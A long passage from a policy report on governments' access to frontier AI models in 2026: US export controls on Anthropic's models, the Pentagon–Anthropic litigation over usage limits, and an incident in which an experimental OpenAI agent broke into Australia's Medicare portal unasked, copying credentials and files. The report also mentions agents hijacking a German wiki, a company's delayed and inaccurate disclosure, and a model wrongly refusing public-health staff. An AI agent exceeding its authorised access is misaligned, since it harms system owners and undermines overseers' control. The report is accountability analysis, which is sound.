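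| US organisations in the annex | Fable 5; a few had Mythos 5 | Older models | Mythos 5, by 30 June | Both models |
| Glasswing partners outside the US | Fable 5; Mythos 5 not stated | Older models | Older models | Fable 5; wider Mythos 5 access still under discussion on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Neither model | Mythos 5 permitted | Both models permitted |

The annex covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Semafor. Anthropic had wanted to reach a total of about 120 organisations in the spring, but the White House objected. This time, every organisation on the list was American and had the government's approval, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Neither Axios nor Semafor names the organisations.

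After the controls ended, the law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about giving Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. A foreign agency waiting for Mythos 5 at the start of July was therefore waiting on an understanding between the company and the US government. That understanding would have been harder to challenge than the original order because there was no longer an order to contest.

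Lutnick also attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. He could restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic added commitments of its own, such as giving US officials early access to important new models and substantial computing power for their tests. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

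Fable also became less useful. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A programmer at a tax agency in Nairobi, for example, now gets a slightly more restrictive Fable because of talks in which Kenya took no part.

### What governments actually lost

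The documented loss is fairly small. Everybody lost Fable 5 for about 19 days, but it had been on sale for only three days before that, too short a time for a ministry to have built a public service around it. All other Claude models stayed available, so most users went back to the models they had used the week before. Software that called Fable 5 directly could have failed until someone switched it to another model. Legion's lawsuit is the best-documented customer complaint.

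Mythos Preview was a separate model. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic stated that its other models were unaffected, so organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including Britain's institute, could keep using it. ENISA could too, if it had already received the model. Anthropic did not mention ENISA in either of its two statements, and ENISA's agreement was at most days old, so whether the agency had the model on 12 June is unclear. At the least, ENISA would have had to wait for Mythos 5 while American companies regained access.

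Some of the larger claims are hard to check. Axios wrote that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but named no country or incident. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the order shut out Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States for a couple of months. The exclusion fits the wording of the order, which covered every foreign government, but the controls lasted 18 days. The article dates Mythos to April, so it may be treating the months when Australia was simply not on Anthropic's list as part of the American ban.

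Australian agencies may have lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Their government's memorandum with Anthropic would not have prevented this, because it doesn't guarantee access to any model.

### How allies and security experts reacted

Allied politicians cared more that Washington could do this at all than about the 19 days. Some European lawmakers called the power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the EU to have its own AI, Sobhan reports. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions made in Washington. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, though this comes from a secondary source, The State of AI.

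The main claim in these arguments is correct, although the arguments were political and several of the people making them had wanted European alternatives long before June. The order treated close allies like adversaries, with no exception for the countries that share intelligence with the United States. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britain from using American models.

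David Wroe, director of AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, told HeadTopics that he understood why the US government and companies want to be careful about who gets such powerful tools, but he wants Australia to be first in line for them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, should never have lost access. Her proposal would help Australia but not Rwanda or Chile, and countries outside the alliance might have to wait longer for access.

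### OpenAI's lists

At the end of June, governments that wanted to replace Fable 5 had limited access to the newest model from OpenAI, the natural alternative. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were. Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite what his company considered optimal. For several days, a ministry abroad that was not among those partners could use neither company's newest models, even if it had contracts with both.

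Anthropic was under an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI was complying with a request. This legal difference had little practical effect on governments left off both lists.

OpenAI also has a longer-running scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security specialists who prove their identity more freedom to use its models for defensive work. Its identity checks show that a company can verify its users if it does so before giving them access. In July OpenAI listed the scheme's partners, so a government can see if it has been left out, which was not possible with Lutnick's annex. But OpenAI still chooses the partners, and a government that thinks it belongs on the list can only ask OpenAI to add it.

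### The prosecutor's email account

The Mythos case had a precedent on a much smaller scale. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

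Politicians across Europe took this as proof that an American company had cut off an international court on Washington's orders. Microsoft denied it, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Microsoft thus accepted that Khan lost his account, but did not say who disconnected him or, if the court did, whether it would have done so if its supplier had not had to comply with US sanctions. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an official lost a service because of US sanctions while the court kept it. The court later decided to move to a European product.

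Microsoft's customer gave each employee a named account, so one person could lose access while his colleagues kept working. But Anthropic couldn't separate one group of users from another, so everybody lost access. Khan had more formal protection in one respect, because the order against him was public and a person under US sanctions can ask the Treasury to take them off the list. Lutnick's letter was private and set out a procedure only for Anthropic.

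### Two gatekeepers and a missing appeal

If a client government wanted access to Mythos, the company could refuse, and if the company agreed, its home government could still refuse, with little obligation on either to explain why.

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and an excluded government had no contract to enforce. A government already paying for Fable 5 had a contract, but such contracts commonly let the supplier suspend a service when the law requires it. That government might have recovered some fees, but no court would have ordered Anthropic to break American export law. Its best argument was commercial, since Anthropic wants to win and keep foreign customers.

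A foreign ministry had even less recourse against the US government. Only Anthropic received the letter, which set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence. The ministry could have hired American lawyers, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. Legion, an American company with American lawyers, dropped its case before getting a ruling.

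Even inside the US government, no step clearly required anyone to consider foreign users. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally help review applications for export licences. Kessler told Congress that a letter of this kind doesn't need their formal approval, and that this one had no interagency review. The State Department, which deals with allied governments, therefore had no formal opportunity to warn that they would object.

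There was some accountability, but it was domestic. Six days after the order, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick that his action raised important questions for the whole American AI industry (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, objected to making policy through private letters, and a Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Congress was a forum in Bovens's sense because it could question an official and controlled his budget, but none of its members answered to voters in Canada or Britain. Allied governments could only complain through diplomatic channels, and some people now propose giving them a standing forum.

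### The rules since June

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's first letter, is the nearest thing to a general procedure for new models. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the US government access up to 30 days before release and works with officials to pick "trusted partners" who get the model early. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler what would happen if a company didn't volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit how a model spreads. That threat makes the scheme only weakly voluntary. Other governments have no role in choosing the trusted partners.

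In October, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) still found no single US federal law on the use or development of AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule covers remote access to advanced chips but not access to models. It requires a licence to supply such chips to data centres anywhere that would rent more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. The new rule therefore continues the June letter's broad reading of what an export is. The bureau did at least publish the rule's text and allow 60 days for comments, which foreign governments and companies can submit.

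The same rule deleted the export-control entry for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The entry came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. Its removal eliminates one legal obstacle for an allied government that hopes to run its own copy of an American model, but the government would still need chips and a company willing to hand over the weights. The rule, in force since 19 November, also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. There are exceptions for certain American-linked companies in the first five countries and for approved ones in the UAE.

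## Who sets the limits on a government's use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Three months before the June 2026 export order, which governed who could use Claude, the US government and Anthropic fought over what a government could do with it. The government, as a customer, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on military use. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

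### "All lawful uses" and two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than ordinary customers get, allowing it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and attack computer systems. The terms still prohibited using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

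In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

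Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, phone and purchase records on millions of people but have no practical way to combine them into a profile of each person until it has a capable model.

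In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires. Lin later noted that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

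Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under section 3252 of Title 10, which protects the military's most sensitive computer systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers federal purchasing more broadly. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

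### What the Pentagon said it feared

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The evidence did not support that warning. Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

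The government also relied on a few incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

Another incident involved a military operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a Pentagon software supplier, and Michael took it as questioning whether Claude should have been involved. The record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

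Michael's better point was about a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, even if it would always say yes.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Under section 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the ban on all business with Anthropic went beyond what the law allows, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that it should have heard the company's side before acting.

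Lin concluded that the government was unlawfully retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and thought two events did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials were discussing how the government might work with Anthropic on Mythos.

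On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that FASCSA applies to "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions".

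According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. It found enough support in Claude's refusal of requests at one agency, a dispute over a military operation, and Anthropic's ability to build new refusals into a later version. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a defence system that might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

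The two courts were therefore considering partly different dangers. Lin showed that Anthropic can't change the version of Claude Gov the Pentagon already has, but Katsas was also concerned about the next version. Anthropic could train that version to refuse more, though the Pentagon would test it first and could reject it. Whether testing would catch every hidden refusal is a hard technical question, but the majority didn't have to answer it because they were deciding only whether the fear was reasonable.

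The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its argument. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted only after he refused the clause. This timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not cause the exclusion. It doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for non-military work. That wider ban was part of the case before Lin, while Katsas and Rao were reviewing only the FASCSA designation.

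Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the law did not cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks whether a transport company that won't send drivers into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk too.

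Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling removed the wider restrictions, so other parts of the government can buy from Anthropic, as the health department planned to do this autumn.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels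 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government. Such requests usually fail, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances.

### The case for the government and the case for the company

Neither court decided who ought to set the limits. The democratic argument for the government is that Americans elect a president and a Congress, which decide what the military may do, and courts can stop it from breaking the law. If Amodei's company has a contract that forbids something Congress permits, an unelected executive has in effect made defence policy. Hegseth called this "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

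Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking the business and keeping control over some lawful uses, because the military then can't be sure what its equipment will do.

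Anthropic's side relies on a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. The customer may then go elsewhere. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If so, Anthropic's refusal left the military free to do anything the law allowed with another company's model.

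That reply is strong as long as other suppliers are willing. If every company able to build a frontier model refused the same use, they could keep the military from doing something that elected politicians had approved. This could happen without coordination, since a few companies with similar views about safety could each write the same clause. In February, though, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, so Anthropic had no veto in practice.

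### The same arguments with a foreign government

Both positions change when the client is another country. Suppose Australia's defence department wanted Claude "for all lawful uses". Australians also elect their government, so Hegseth's argument against vendor limits should apply there too. But his own government would hardly accept that. The United States routinely restricts what foreign armed forces may do with American technology, and the June order showed how far it would go with Claude.

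The argument fails for the United Arab Emirates, whose people can't vote their rulers out. There, "all lawful uses" would mean whatever the rulers permit, because they could change the law. A company could offer the clause only to democracies, but then its lawyers would have to decide which countries qualify. That would give the company more power over foreign states than it gets from the two limits Hegseth objected to.

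Anthropic's position can also protect people in one country and leave people in another less safe. An interior ministry might want a model to identify everyone who attended an opposition rally. If local law allows this, the company's refusal may be the only thing protecting the people who went. But the company might also refuse a small country that wants a model's help monitoring its border against attacks by an armed group. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, but the small country may have no other supplier, and its voters have no influence over Anthropic's policy.

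A refusal is easier to defend when the company announces the limit before signing, applies it to its own country's government too and gives the client time to switch. Anthropic did fairly well on all three with the Pentagon. The two limits were in its terms from the start, and it kept them despite the risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts, or even billions by its own estimate. Foreign governments can take some comfort from this, since it shows that the company doesn't always do what Washington wants. But a government like Rwanda's is unlikely to negotiate away limits that the US government could not.

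The fear that persuaded the D.C. Circuit is also more realistic for most foreign clients because, unlike the Pentagon, they usually depend on a hosted service that Anthropic can change or suspend. The commercial service can also intervene during use, whereas Claude Gov's monitoring system can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

### Whom the limits protect

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare protects people of any nationality, while the ban on mass surveillance covers only Americans. In one email Amodei argued that Claude could lead an agency to collect more information than it intended about "U.S. persons", a term that in American surveillance law mainly means citizens and permanent residents. He did not ask the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of anyone else, and the terms he offered allowed foreign intelligence work.

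OpenAI sets different limits. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three restrictions in its Pentagon contract: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. "Domestic" could refer to where the surveillance takes place or to whose government is doing it. The contract wording OpenAI published in March settles this for the Pentagon by ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The contract restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can loosen that limit without asking OpenAI.

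If an American intelligence agency bought the phone location records of everyone in Santiago and analysed them with Claude or GPT, neither company's limit would apply, because the surveillance would be neither domestic nor directed at Americans. Chilean civil servants could meanwhile be taking OpenAI's training under their government's agreement. The memorandum contains no promise that OpenAI won't help another client spy on Chileans.

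Applying OpenAI's rule to each client separately would stop Australia from using GPT for mass surveillance of Australians and the United States from using it on Americans. But each government could still use GPT to watch the other's citizens and share the results.

There are reasons for a limit that covers only spying on Americans. Every large state spies abroad, and a company that refused to help with foreign intelligence could not work for any intelligence service. The US constitution and surveillance laws also protect Americans far more than foreigners, so the limit extends a distinction the law already makes. These reasons may satisfy an American voter, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the same company has good reason to ask for broader wording, such as a ban on mass surveillance of any civilian population.

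### Contracts, policies and training

A company can put a limit in a contract, announce it as a policy or train it into the model.

Anthropic's two exceptions were contract terms that neither side could change alone, so the Pentagon had to threaten the company to get rid of them. But Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the company would have learned of it only from a leak or a careless remark. The people under surveillance could not have sued under the contract, because they were not parties to it.

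OpenAI's National Security Principles are a policy the company published on 8 July 2026, after consulting its staff and David Kris, an outside national security expert. They apply to its current and future work with national security and law enforcement agencies, which would include its cybersecurity partners in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries. OpenAI can rewrite the principles without asking any of these partners, and the announcement names nobody outside the company who checks whether it follows them. A public promise still has some force, because journalists and employees can compare it with what the company does. A client government could get stronger protection by copying the principles into its contract, so that OpenAI would need its consent to change them for that client.

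OpenAI thinks elected politicians should settle many of these questions, and it supports legislation on military AI and domestic surveillance. A law would answer Hegseth's objection to company executives making policy. But an American law would probably protect Americans first, for the same reason the contracts do.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power comes from a fair process, whether anything can still check or reverse it, and whether those seeking it are acting openly. One absolute rule forbids Claude from helping any group seize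 extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

These passages protect people whatever their nationality. They also go beyond the law, because Anthropic wants Claude to support checks and balances even where no law requires them. This aim is hard to reconcile with allowing "all lawful uses". If a ruler lawfully abolished the courts and then asked for help tracking down the judges, the supplier might be willing to honour the contract but the model might refuse.

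Trained rules also have weaknesses. Claude can't verify what a user tells it, and an official could split a large surveillance project into hundreds of harmless-looking requests. Claude may also refuse legitimate work, as it did at the public health agency. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a government using a version like Claude Gov would need to ask which parts apply.

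| Type of limit | Who can change it? | Who can enforce it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term, such as Anthropic's two exceptions | The company and the client, by agreement | Either side, in court or by ending the contract | The company may never learn of a breach |
| Published policy, such as OpenAI's principles | The company alone | The company; outsiders can only apply pressure | The company can rewrite it at any time |
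| Trained rule, such as Claude's constitution | The company alone, by training a new model | The company, through the model's refusals | Users can deceive the model, and it can misjudge a request |

Of the three, only training can stop a forbidden use as someone attempts it. It was also one of the factors the D.C. Circuit counted against Anthropic. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon's worry was reasonable because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". If that ruling stands, a company that wants American defence contracts will have a reason to put its limits only in writing, where they are weakest, instead of training them into the model.

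### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft has enforced a limit on a foreign government. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and applies this rule in every country.

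Microsoft's rule is broader than the two AI companies' limits because it covers "civilians", which protects Palestinians from Israel as well as Israelis from their own government. Microsoft could also enforce the rule, since the recordings were on its servers and it could switch the services off. Anthropic could not have done the same with Claude Gov.

But Microsoft didn't discover the problem itself. It had promised its customers privacy, so it did not read the unit's files. After the article appeared, Microsoft examined its own business records, which supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The *Guardian* later reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The surveillance may therefore have continued after Microsoft withdrew.

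Microsoft decided on its own what its rule meant and whether the unit had broken it. Israel's defence ministry could raise the matter with the company and kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded had no contract with Microsoft, and its announcement offered them no way to find out whether they had been recorded.

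## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, got into non-public files on a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Nobody had asked it to do this. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the incident.

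### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised steps to reach material the public can't see. The portal is an old system that researchers use for Medicare statistics, and is separate from the systems that hold people's claims.

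The agent copied internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI apologised for this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. The company has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public, he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

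OpenAI's first email to Services Australia said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But the September apology lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An agency's security staff need to know about leaked credentials so they can replace them quickly.

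The second came from Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who said OpenAI's contact with three other agencies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later OpenAI wrote that its models had obtained internal settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It said the models had not accessed records about individuals at any of the agencies. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth.

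### How 98 days passed

The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. The table divides that time into four parts. It counts from 18 June, the date most reports give, though it was already early 19 June in Australia.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor Australia notices | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but doesn't tell Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
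| Services Australia has the email but the prime minister's office doesn't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knows but the public doesn't | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then checked its earlier training runs for similar behaviour and found the intrusion into the Medicare portal. Services Australia had not noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Auditors had already found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

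Kwon said the company waited another 30 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its security team then emailed an address the public uses to report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

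Albanese had good reason to complain about OpenAI's delay, but his own government took nine days to pass the news to his office. OpenAI may also have missed a chance to tell a minister in person. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the email. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then.

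OpenAI's handling of another incident makes its silence harder to excuse. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had done so (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that nobody intended. It was working on the problem with dozens of government agencies worldwide, it said, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. By then it had known about the Medicare portal incident for more than three weeks. The email to Services Australia followed within about a week, so the press coverage may have hastened it, though the timing alone doesn't prove that.

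### No law required the email

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, apparently without any legal duty to do so. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose intrusions by their agents.

Australian privacy law requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. According to Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, the notice must describe the breach and the information concerned, and recommend what people should do. But this duty falls on whoever holds the information, here Services Australia, and the agent apparently reached no personal information.

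Australia's cyber rules have the same gap. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious incidents within 12 hours and lesser ones within 72, but the rules are meant for organisations under attack. Lawmakers had little reason to require intruders to report, since criminals would ignore the requirement. Unlike most intruders, an AI company has a legal department, keeps records of what its agents did and may be willing to disclose an intrusion. If a 72-hour limit had applied to OpenAI from 11 August, Australia would have known by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did.

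OpenAI's dealings with the Australian government don't appear to have filled this gap. Albanese criticised the company for taking "way too long", not for breaking an agreement. An ordinary supply contract might not have helped either, because the model that entered the portal was not a product and OpenAI was not running it for an Australian customer. Even Anthropic's memorandum with Australia sets no deadline for reporting a danger.

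### What Australia could do to OpenAI

A parliamentary committee was already examining AI when Albanese revealed the breach. It called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon. An Australian committee can summon witnesses who are in the country, but it cannot practically enforce a summons against someone in San Francisco. The committee could have questioned staff from OpenAI's Sydney office instead, but they would probably have known little about a training run in another country.

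Kwon appeared in Sydney on 6 October before the committee's 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members, and opened with an apology. When members asked why OpenAI hadn't called ministers immediately, he said colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He conceded that they should have contacted ministers. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

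The hearing met most of Bovens's test for accountability but was weak on consequences. The committee could damage OpenAI's reputation and recommend new laws, but it could not fine the company. The Straits Times observes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman's absence also reduced the publicity.

The most revealing documents came from the government's files. At Senator Fatima Payman's request, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages on 23 November. Parliament could get OpenAI's messages because officials had received them. OpenAI's internal messages from August would show why the company waited, but those are in the United States.

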